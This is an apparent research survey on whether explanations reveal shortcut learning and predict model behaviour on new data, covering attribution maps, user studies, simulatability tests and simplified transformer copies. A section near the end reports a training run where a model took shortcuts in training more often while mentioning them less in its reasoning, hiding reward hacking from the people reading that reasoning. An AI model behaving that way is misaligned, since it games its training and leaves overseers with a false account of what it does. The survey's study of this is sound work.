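| Similarity of the two networks' maps on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Match with the tag when the network ignores it | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The most damaging result is in the dog photographs, where the heat map matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it (0.76) than when the network relied on it (0.71). A bright tag in a heat map is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Guided backpropagation was the best of the four attribution methods at highlighting a known tag, with scores of 0.76 to 0.88, but it also gave the most similar maps for the two networks on tagged images. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, where the match with the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 even for networks that relied on the blur.

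The scores for ordinary images are harder to interpret. On the researchers' own scale, scores of 0.32 to 0.42 indicate weak similarity, so the maps of the two networks did differ. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown shortcut. This conclusion is reasonable for a person who has one network and no normal one to compare it with, especially since two normal networks may also produce different maps. But it leaves open whether a computer could use the difference.

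Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms. It had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, gave no sign of a problem. Ranking training examples could even be misleading. One common check is whether the top-ranked examples belong to the same class as the test image, and networks that relied on a shortcut did better on this check.

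### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings:

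| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, shortcut model | Warning, normal model | Warning, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were both warned and shown concept activation scores rejected the shortcut model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people without a warning.

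The ratings were slightly more favourable to explanations. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the shortcut model a median of 3 on a five-point scale and the normal model a 4, while people without explanations gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have caused some doubt, though a rating of 3 wouldn't stop a hospital from using a faulty model. Ranked examples didn't help people tell the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude, and among people who got a warning but no explanation, the shortcut model had the higher rating.

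### Why it matters what the user suspects

Each of these methods requires the engineer to make a choice that depends on suspecting the right shortcut. To see the tag in a heat map, she needs an image with a tag and the map for the class linked to the tag. To use concept activation, she has to think of tags as a concept and collect examples. To learn about the tag from ranked training examples, she has to start with a tagged test image.

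Inspecting a random sample of images may not be enough. If one X-ray in 100 has a tag and she inspects 20, the chance that she sees any tag is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If she did see one, she would still have to treat the bright spot as a warning, and the false-alarm scores suggest that a sound network would produce similar bright spots. If the shortcut is a blurred background, there is no distinct object for her to notice.

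This also explains why the husky experiment went so well. The students had no warning either, but they had hints that a hospital receiving a finished network does not get: about half of their ten photographs showed the shortcut, both errors were related to it, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier worked.

Automating the search for concepts helps only a little. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried it, the segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

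Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a tag can test this more directly, by pasting the tag onto untagged X-rays and counting how many answers change. This is how Adebayo and colleagues established what their networks relied on in the first place. Because the test involves no explanation, it avoids Rudin's worry that an explanation may misdescribe the model.

*UNMASK* (2026) applies similar reasoning to text classifiers. For each candidate cue, such as a word that usually appears in positive reviews, it finds the training examples that contain the cue but have a different label. If, for example, a model calls 30% of the negative reviews with the word "Oscar" positive, but only 8% of the other negative reviews, the cue passes a first screening and the method then tests it with altered texts.

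Post hoc explanations would therefore be most useful for suggesting which shortcuts to suspect, but the evidence that they help is weakest for this use.

### Comparing explanations by machine

People may overlook information that an explanation contains, so Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 shortcut-reliant and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, so guessing would give 0.5.

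| Image set and shortcut | Heat maps | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, small square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise on every pixel | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes, small square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D shapes, noise on every pixel | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5, even for noise with no particular location. On the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with heat maps of images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the class linked to it. The researchers saw nothing in those maps that would give a person a clue. Learning a shortcut evidently changed how the networks handled unrelated images too.

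Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. On one set of toy images, pure-noise heat maps scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, and perfect heat maps scored 1.000. On Cardozo and colleagues' own measure, the noise scored 0.51 and the perfect maps 0.82. This is a good reason not to give much weight to the absolute size of Adebayo and colleagues' scores. The comparison between tags a network uses and tags it ignores is less affected, since it applies the same method and ideal map to both networks. The criticism does not apply to the study with 200 people.

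However, the machine comparison has a serious weakness as a practical tool. The shortcut was unknown only in that nobody pointed it out in the explanation. Somebody had to know about it to build 100 networks that relied on it, and the classifier was trained on the same shortcut it was later used to detect. An engineer using this method would first have to suspect the hospital tag and then train 200 networks, when she could test the model by pasting tags onto X-rays. The method would be far more valuable if a classifier trained on tags, stripes and noise could recognise a kind of shortcut that was not in its training data.

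### Grouping explanations for people to check

A less demanding method is to have a computer group thousands of explanations and a person look at the groups. Spectral Relevance Analysis does this with heat maps. If a network recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright notice in the corner of the image, the maps should form two clusters. The person has to recognise that the second cluster is odd, but doesn't need to suspect the notice in advance.

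Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried this with few images and very few exceptions to the shortcut, conditions that resemble medical work. The clustering struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. That is a problem because an ordinary test is also unlikely to expose a shortcut with few exceptions. The study focused mainly on repairing models, and methods that used explanations generally did this better than those that didn't. The most consistent method generated slightly altered images that changed the network's answer and added them to the training data. Explanations may help developers improve a model's performance in new settings even if they are poor at revealing an unsuspected shortcut.

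Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, had more success with sound. Their method looks for concepts that recur in the explanations of many recordings, and people then check the list. It reliably uncovered the shortcuts in their experiments, such as a model's reliance on laughter to predict applause. But laughter, like snow, is easy to recognise once a method has singled it out.

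Any such check also depends on the quality of the explanations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) sorted explanations of three image networks by plausibility. The networks mostly relied on relevant concepts, but many decisions also involved irrelevant ones. VGG, the oldest design, had the least plausible explanations. The paper warns that this may reflect how well its method translated VGG's internal values into concepts rather than how VGG makes decisions.

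These newer studies differ too much in design from Adebayo and colleagues' study to show whether its result would hold for 2026 models. Defenders of post hoc explanations still have to answer that result. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists missed shortcuts among the criticisms of such explanations, along with the finding that they can look reassuring even for an untrained network.

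### Measuring explanations in the new setting

Some researchers have stopped asking people to interpret explanations and treat them as data. They measure explanations in bulk and use the result to estimate how well a model will do elsewhere, or at least to detect that something has changed. How useful this is for judging a model in advance depends on what each method needs from the new setting:

| Method | Needed from the new setting | Other requirement | Result |
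|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution factors | About ten examples | A suspected bad habit | A ranking of models |
| Explanation Shift | Many examples without labels | Similar examples from the old setting | A warning that the model is behaving differently |
| Decision Pattern Shift | Examples with correct labels | The training data | A number that rises with the model's error |

Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) studied the first of these in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*. Their models decided, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying every clause it contains. A model that relies on this shortcut would wrongly infer from "Unless the doctors ran, the lawyers encouraged the scientists" that the doctors ran. They prepared models that did about equally well on familiar data but made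 such errors to different degrees. The task was to predict which of two models would do better on a test set full of cases where the shortcut fails, using ten examples from that set.

One way is to count each model's correct answers on the ten examples. The other is to compute a "factor", a simple formula based on the attribution scores of certain words. In the example above, the factor measures how much weight the model gives to "Unless". The table shows how often each approach ranked a pair of models correctly, with chance at about 50%:

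| Approach | Paraphrases with swapped words | Shared word sequences | Contained clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Best factor designed for the trap | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Best other factor | 74.3% | 69.2% | 75.2% |

The attributions improved the ranking by 0.7 to 5.5 percentage points, but only for someone who knew which shortcut to expect. Without that knowledge, counting correct answers was clearly better. Factors were most useful when the models had similar accuracy. In an artificial task, a factor always correctly ranked two models with accuracies of 95% and 98%, while ten answers did so only 58% of the time.

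Factors also have the advantage of not needing labels for the ten examples. This could matter for a hospital that has scans from new patients but must wait months for a firm diagnosis. Factors were less dependable for comparing different types of network. In those comparisons, the same model scored better on some factors almost every time, whichever ten examples the researchers drew, and that model was sometimes the worse one.

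Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, need no suspicion about a particular shortcut. They use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features so that the shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. For a linear model with independent features, the share of feature i is

Sᵢ = aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where aᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average. The method calculates these shares for old and new cases and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier's AUC is about 0.5, the model is using its features in the same way as before.

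Comparing a model's explanations across datasets can reveal changes that simpler checks miss. In one simulation, two features kept their individual distributions but became slightly correlated. Tests on each feature separately found no change, but the Shapley values clearly differed. The method also ignores changes in features that the model doesn't use. In a test on real data, a model trained on 2014 records from California predicted who has a long commute. Among the places tested with 2018 data, its explanations differed most in Puerto Rico, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

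But explanations can change without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and the model has learned it perfectly. If x₁ at first lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and the two then swap ranges, the model's explanations change completely while its predictions remain correct.

The opposite error is more dangerous, and it can happen in the two-hospital example. Half of all scans at the first hospital carry the tag that Model B associates with illness. If half of the scans at the second hospital carry it too, Model B's explanations will have the same distribution at both hospitals, and the method will give no warning even though accuracy has fallen from 95% to 50%. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, their method can't detect a changed relation between features and outcomes, and so can't predict a loss of performance.

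Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, report a much closer link with error. Their method adapts Grad-CAM, a popular way of making heat maps for image networks. Such a network contains many channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The contribution of channel k to an answer is

pₖ = wₖ · aₖ,

where aₖ is the channel's average activity and wₖ is the average gradient of the answer's score with respect to that activity. The contributions of all the channels form a list p(x), the "decision pattern" for image x. The shift is its distance from p̄, the average pattern for training images of the same class:

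shift(x) = 1 − cos(p(x), p̄).

With three channels and an average pattern of (0.8, 0.6, 0), a new image with the pattern (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a shift of 0.04. An image with the pattern (0, 0.6, 0.8), which uses a channel that is zero in the average pattern, has a shift of 0.64.

Deng and colleagues compared this number with the generalisation gap, measured here as the error on a test image minus the average training error for its class. The relation was nearly linear, with correlations of at least 0.78 for individual images across three collections of photographs and several convolutional networks. This is partly due to how they define the pattern, because the contributions add up to roughly the network's score for the correct answer, and the error depends directly on that score.

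Most of the evidence for the straight line comes from test images drawn from the same source as the training data. To test new settings, the researchers trained one type of network and looked at how the distribution of shifts changed. It moved steadily upwards as they added simulated snow, blur and loss of contrast, which reduced accuracy by about 25%, 50% and 70%. When a network had learned to recognise digits by colour and the colours were then randomised, the shifts split into several groups. This suggests that the measure responds to shortcuts as well as to poor image quality.

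The main obstacle to using the method in advance is that it needs the correct label for each test image, because it compares the image with the average for its true class. Someone who has the labels can calculate the error directly. Deng and colleagues suggest that their approach could give early warning of poor generalisation, but it would then have to use the class the network predicts. That version might well miss a shortcut. At the second hospital, a healthy patient's scan with the "ill" tag would produce much the same pattern in Model B as the scans of sick patients it was trained on, so it would appear normal.

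## Do language models' own explanations predict what they will do on new inputs?

Lipton's example of a text explanation needed two models, one to play a game and another to describe its strategy in words. A large language model can now answer a question and explain its own answer. A doctor could ask one why it suspects heart disease and read that the patient's age and chest pain were decisive. She might then expect a different answer for a patient ten years younger, and could check whether the model gives one.

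A language model can write an explanation before or after its answer. Reasoning written before the answer, often called a chain of thought, becomes part of the text from which the model produces the answer, so it can affect the answer, though the answer might have been the same without it. A justification written afterwards can't have had any effect. Experiments so far haven't found that reasoning written first is a better guide to a model's behaviour than a later justification, although this difference makes it seem likely.

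### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it supports

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced a test of language models' explanations of their own answers, called counterfactual simulatability, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a related question. The researchers then ask the model the related question and compare its answer with the reader's prediction.

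A language model's explanation can be sensible and still give readers a wrong idea of what the model will do on new inputs. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that bacon is pork and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

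Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. One consisted of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and the other was to choose which of two replies people had preferred. Language models wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation. For the yes-or-no task, human readers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each related question. They found that it did for about 59% of them, and the researchers dropped the rest. The score is

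precision = (predictions that match the model's answer) / (related questions to which the explanation implies an answer).

GPT-4 replaced the human readers on the second task, after a check showed that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

| Task | Model | Reasoning first | Justification afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
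| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferred replies | GPT-3.5 | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| Preferred replies | GPT-4 | 93.0% | 91.5% |

The measure detects bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But readers could not have picked out the misleading explanations by how convincing they seemed, because precision was almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of plausibility (about 0.02).

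A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, and a reader who knows the facts may predict the model's answer without any explanation. The 2023 figures show how often a reader who trusts the explanation will be right, but not how much the explanation helped.

### What explanations add

Two studies from 2026 make this comparison. The more favourable is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases came from tables of real records, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Five other language models acted as readers and predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The main measure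 is the share of the readers' errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

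Explanations helped readers predict the answers of all 18 models, but helped least for the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B. Better readers benefited less. The best of the five was already right 79.4% of the time and improved by about five percentage points, while the weakest improved by about twelve. Without an explanation, readers too often expected the answer to change when it did not, and correcting this bias accounted for part of the gain.

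An explanation could help because it gives a sensible reason for the answer, even if that reason doesn't describe the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. These substitutes worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 models, they removed 31.7% of the errors, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations, the largest difference among the five families. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some information about their own workings that an outsider lacks. The difference appeared in every family, so it is probably real, but explanations from another capable model that gave the same answer provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

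Some explanations led every reader to predict the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. That contradicts the stated principle, but both answers fit a preference for sparing women.

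After reading the explanation, all five readers mispredicted the larger models in about 6% to 9% of cases, and the smallest in up to 15%. This count includes cases whether or not any reader was right beforehand, so some were probably just hard to predict. Explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of errors on average. They made predictions of Gemma 3 12B's moral choices clearly worse.

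### People gained confidence more than accuracy

Results for human readers are weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Reading a model's explanations could therefore make someone deciding whether to use it much more confident in their predictions without making those predictions much more accurate.

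The volunteers' reasons for their predictions suggest when explanations help. They did well when the model's explanation included a criterion that applied directly to the new question. But an irrelevant detail could mislead them. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

Language models that acted as readers in the same study improved far more, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 31 for the weaker one. On one type of question, the weaker model started at 40.5%, which is worse than guessing. It was probably declining to answer some questions, so part of its gain may come from guessing more often. Tests with language models as readers therefore can't establish how much explanations would help a doctor.

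Neither 2026 study found an advantage for reasoning written before the answer. In Hong and Roth's study, justifications written afterwards did very slightly better. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations to users were more useful than their reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning was more than five times as long and its important points were harder to find. These results show only that readers predicted no better from the reasoning, which may still have played a part in producing the answers.

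### How new the inputs were

Both studies used inputs that were new to the reader but very close to the original. Mayne and colleagues drew both cases in each pair from the same dataset, so there was no distribution shift. They had a good reason to keep the cases close, since an explanation of one answer may lack the information needed to predict another. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the reader also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

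That makes the test of the explanation cleaner, but it leaves out the difficulty of judging a new setting. A patient's record at another hospital may differ in dozens of ways at once, including some that the model had no reason to mention at the first hospital. The 2026 results are good evidence that explanations help predict a model's answers to similar cases, but they give little reason to expect the same help with a new hospital.

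### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

An explanation can support correct predictions on familiar inputs and still describe the wrong method. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two paths working in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses something like a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

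When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so it had not written out the carrying before reaching 95.

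The two accounts agree about 36 + 59, and about any other sum that Haiku gets right. A simulatability test on such sums would give the schoolbook explanation full marks. They differ on less familiar problems:

| Problem | If the model carries digits | If the model combines an estimate with a last digit |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 95 |
| 4,736 + 2,859 | 7,595, or a slip such as 7,585 if it misses a carry | A number near 7,600 that ends in 5, but perhaps with wrong digits in the middle |
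| The year of a journal volume | No reason to expect the same steps | The same table may help whenever the answer depends on adding a 6 and a 9 |

If the estimate for the four-digit sum is accurate to within 1%, or about 76 either way, fifteen numbers in that range end in 5, so the estimate and the last digit aren't enough to determine the answer. For a two-digit sum, they are enough if the estimate is off by less than 5. A reader who believed the schoolbook explanation would expect Haiku to handle longer sums by repeating the same steps, but would test longer sums before relying on it if they knew about the two paths. The researchers traced the paths on two-digit sums, so Haiku may well have other paths that supply the middle digits of longer ones.

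The researchers did test the prediction about journals. The part of the network that handles "6 plus 9" was also active when Haiku completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which ends in 5 because 9 + 6 = 15. When the researchers replaced this part's activity with that of the part for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Haiku's own explanation gave no reason to expect this.

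The schoolbook account could be accurate if Haiku wrote out the column sums before answering. The carried digit would then be in the text, and the model could use it to produce the next digit. Researchers could test whether it did so by changing the carried digit and seeing whether the answer changed with it.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Haiku's explanation was wrong even though nobody had given the model a reason to hide how it adds. Training can also discourage a model from mentioning what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. As with the scanner tag, success during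 training may not carry over to real use.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

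The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. There is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions of shortcuts, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

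The figures also show how much an absence of stated shortcuts is worth. If a model takes a shortcut on a share q of its tasks, and fails to mention a share s of those shortcuts, then the chance that an answer with no stated shortcut still used one is

qs / (qs + 1 − q),

assuming that it never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. Suppose that the model took shortcuts on 200 of 1,000 tasks at the start of training, and that the 26% rise applies to this number:

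| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 200 | 252 |
| Shortcuts mentioned | 178 | 160 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 22 | 92 |
| Chance that an answer with no stated shortcut used one | 3% | 11% |

The number of stated shortcuts falls while the number taken rises, so a developer who relied on the reasoning would wrongly conclude that shortcuts had become less common. The absence of a stated shortcut is still some evidence of sound behaviour in this example, since most answers that stated no shortcut did not use one. But the strength of that evidence depends on s, which nobody can learn from the reasoning alone. Google had to examine the solutions as well. A developer who measured s on familiar tasks would still have to assume that it stays the same in the new setting.

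An explanation is more useful when it mentions a shortcut than when it doesn't. If a model that reads scans writes that it relies on the scanner tag, a developer can check this by swapping the tags. If it never mentions the tag, it may be ignoring it, using it without being able to report this, as with Haiku's addition, or using it after training that discouraged mentioning it.

Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls the content of its written reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. Recent models also solve more problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less text that could reveal a shortcut.

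## Does an explanation that fits familiar data still fit in a new setting?

The schoolbook account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds would have passed any test on easy sums, although the model used another method. Researchers' explanations carry a similar risk, because researchers usually check them on the kind of data they used to make them. Suppose they replace a network with a simpler copy that people can understand, and the copy gives the same answer as the network on 99% of familiar cases. The other 1% might be exactly the patients with a rare implant. If such patients make up 40% of cases at another hospital, the copy will match the network on only 60% of cases there, and studying it will be a poor way to predict what the network does.

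### Balanced brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this mismatch in very small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained the networks on balanced-bracket languages. Strings in these languages contain only brackets, and each opening bracket is closed by one of the same type after every bracket opened inside it has closed. For example, ([]){} is balanced and ([)] is not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open there, so ([{}]) reaches a depth of three.

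These languages are useful for such a test because researchers know the exact rule, which is that a closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. They also allow nesting, as do sentences and computer code, in which one clause or block can sit inside another.

The training data were 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks learned a two-step method. The first layer works out the depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the most recent open bracket. This second step relies on attention, in which the network compares a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position and gives more weight to the positions that match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified it in three ways:

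- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions in which these lists vary most, based on a sample of 1,000 training strings.
- Clustering sorts the lists into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the single best match. It needs no data, because it changes only the way the network uses the matches.

They then compared each simplified copy with the original network:

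| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Copies made by reduction or clustering | Copy with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing, new choices of bracket type | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New patterns, same maximum depth | Nearly perfect | Worse match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Worse match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

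With only four dimensions, the reduced copy made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns the original was still nearly perfect, but the copy often disagreed with it. A researcher who studied this copy would have expected the original to generalise worse than it did.

A researcher who studied the copy with one-hot attention would have made the opposite mistake and expected too much of the original. At unfamiliar depths, the original often gave the most weight to the correct bracket but also gave some to other brackets, which could spoil its prediction. The copy ignored them, so it did slightly better. A simplification can therefore either understate or overstate how well a model generalises, and a developer can't compensate just by being more cautious. The one-hot copy also matched the original on new patterns but not on new depths, so a match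 under one kind of shift did not guarantee a match under another.

### What the copies left out

The simplified lists captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or an even depth, but lost some of the finer detail. This loss can go unnoticed. An extreme example would be a copy that looks for the most recent opening bracket at any odd depth when the correct one is at depth one. After ([] it correctly finds the round bracket, but after ([{}] it wrongly finds the curly bracket, which is at depth three. The copy would still be perfect on strings nested at most two deep, because odd and even are enough to tell depth one from depth two.

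The real networks also made this type of error. When they attended to the wrong bracket, it was often two levels too deep or too shallow. A copy with eight dimensions reproduced this pattern at shallow depths but failed on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch. First, the sample used to choose the dimensions contained no deep strings, so adding some might have helped. Second, a feature can be important to a network's answers while accounting for little of the variation in its internal activity, and dimensionality reduction drops such features first.

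*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) provides evidence for the second reason. The researchers trained networks to report two facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new lists, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in their internal activity. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed almost no trace of the hard fact, so a researcher who kept only those directions might conclude that the network ignored it. Teaching the hard fact first reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

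A summary that captures most of a network's activity may therefore miss something the network needs. Familiar data may not reveal the omission if the remaining features are usually enough to give the same answers.

### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on a more practical task. They trained somewhat larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. Each layer of these transformers has several attention heads, which calculate attention separately, and the researchers reduced the dimensions of one head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java.

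More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text also indicates which bracket comes next, so a network does not need to track depth precisely. The gap in new languages was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to find the earlier occurrence of a name and copy what followed it. A researcher relying on its simplified version would underestimate how well the network can copy a variable name in PHP.

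These networks were tiny compared with commercial language models, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They expect that simplifying several connected parts at once might cause larger mismatches. They note that neuroscientists have had the same problem. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids, which could not have revealed that some cells respond only to an object moving differently from its background.

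### Faithfulness scores on unfamiliar reviews

Feature attribution has a similar problem, and the scores researchers use to check attributions can hide it. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained language models to classify reviews as positive or negative. They tested each model on reviews like those in its training data and on reviews from two other sources. They used five attribution methods to pick out the words that seemed to matter most, and two scores to measure how faithful these choices were.

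Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when the chosen words disappear:

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without the chosen words)).

Sufficiency measures how much of that confidence remains when the model receives only the chosen words. The researchers used the model's response to a blank input to rescale both scores to between 0 and 1, and averaged them over choices of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

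They expected the scores to fall on unfamiliar reviews, but many rose, and the scores for randomly chosen words often rose too. The table shows comprehensiveness for a model trained on Yelp, a site where people mostly review restaurants and other businesses. The F1 score measures the model's performance out of 100. DeepLift compares each unit's activity with its activity for a blank input, and scaled attention multiplies the attention each word receives by a gradient.

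| Reviews | Model's F1 | Random words | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Film reviews, SST | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Film reviews, IMDB | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLift's lead over random words is 0.04 in every row, although its score rises from 0.16 to 0.23. Both scores may rise because the model's confidence is less stable on unfamiliar text, so removing any words has a larger effect. Someone who saw only the DeepLift column would think the explanations had become more faithful as the model got worse.

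Random words sometimes scored higher than a real attribution method. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27, DeepLift 0.25 and plain attention 0.22. Scaled attention beat random words in every comparison. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend relying on an attribution method in a new setting only if it scores above random words there. This check needs no correct labels, because both scores depend only on the model's confidence, so a developer could run it as soon as they had some texts from the new setting.

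### Models that choose their words first

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested select-then-predict models, which build the explanation into the model. One part selects some of the words, and another part classifies the text from those words alone. In any setting, therefore, the answer depends only on the selected words. But the selection doesn't show why the first part chose those words or whether they mean the same thing in a new setting. For example, "unpredictable" may be praise in a film review but a complaint in a car review.

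The researchers tested two designs, HardKuma and FRESH, on 12 combinations of training reviews and unfamiliar test reviews. In nine of them, HardKuma's performance did not differ significantly from that of a similar model that read the full text. The same was true of FRESH in five, and only when it used one of the two best attribution methods to select the words. FRESH with these methods still performed better than HardKuma overall, probably because it was built on a stronger language model.

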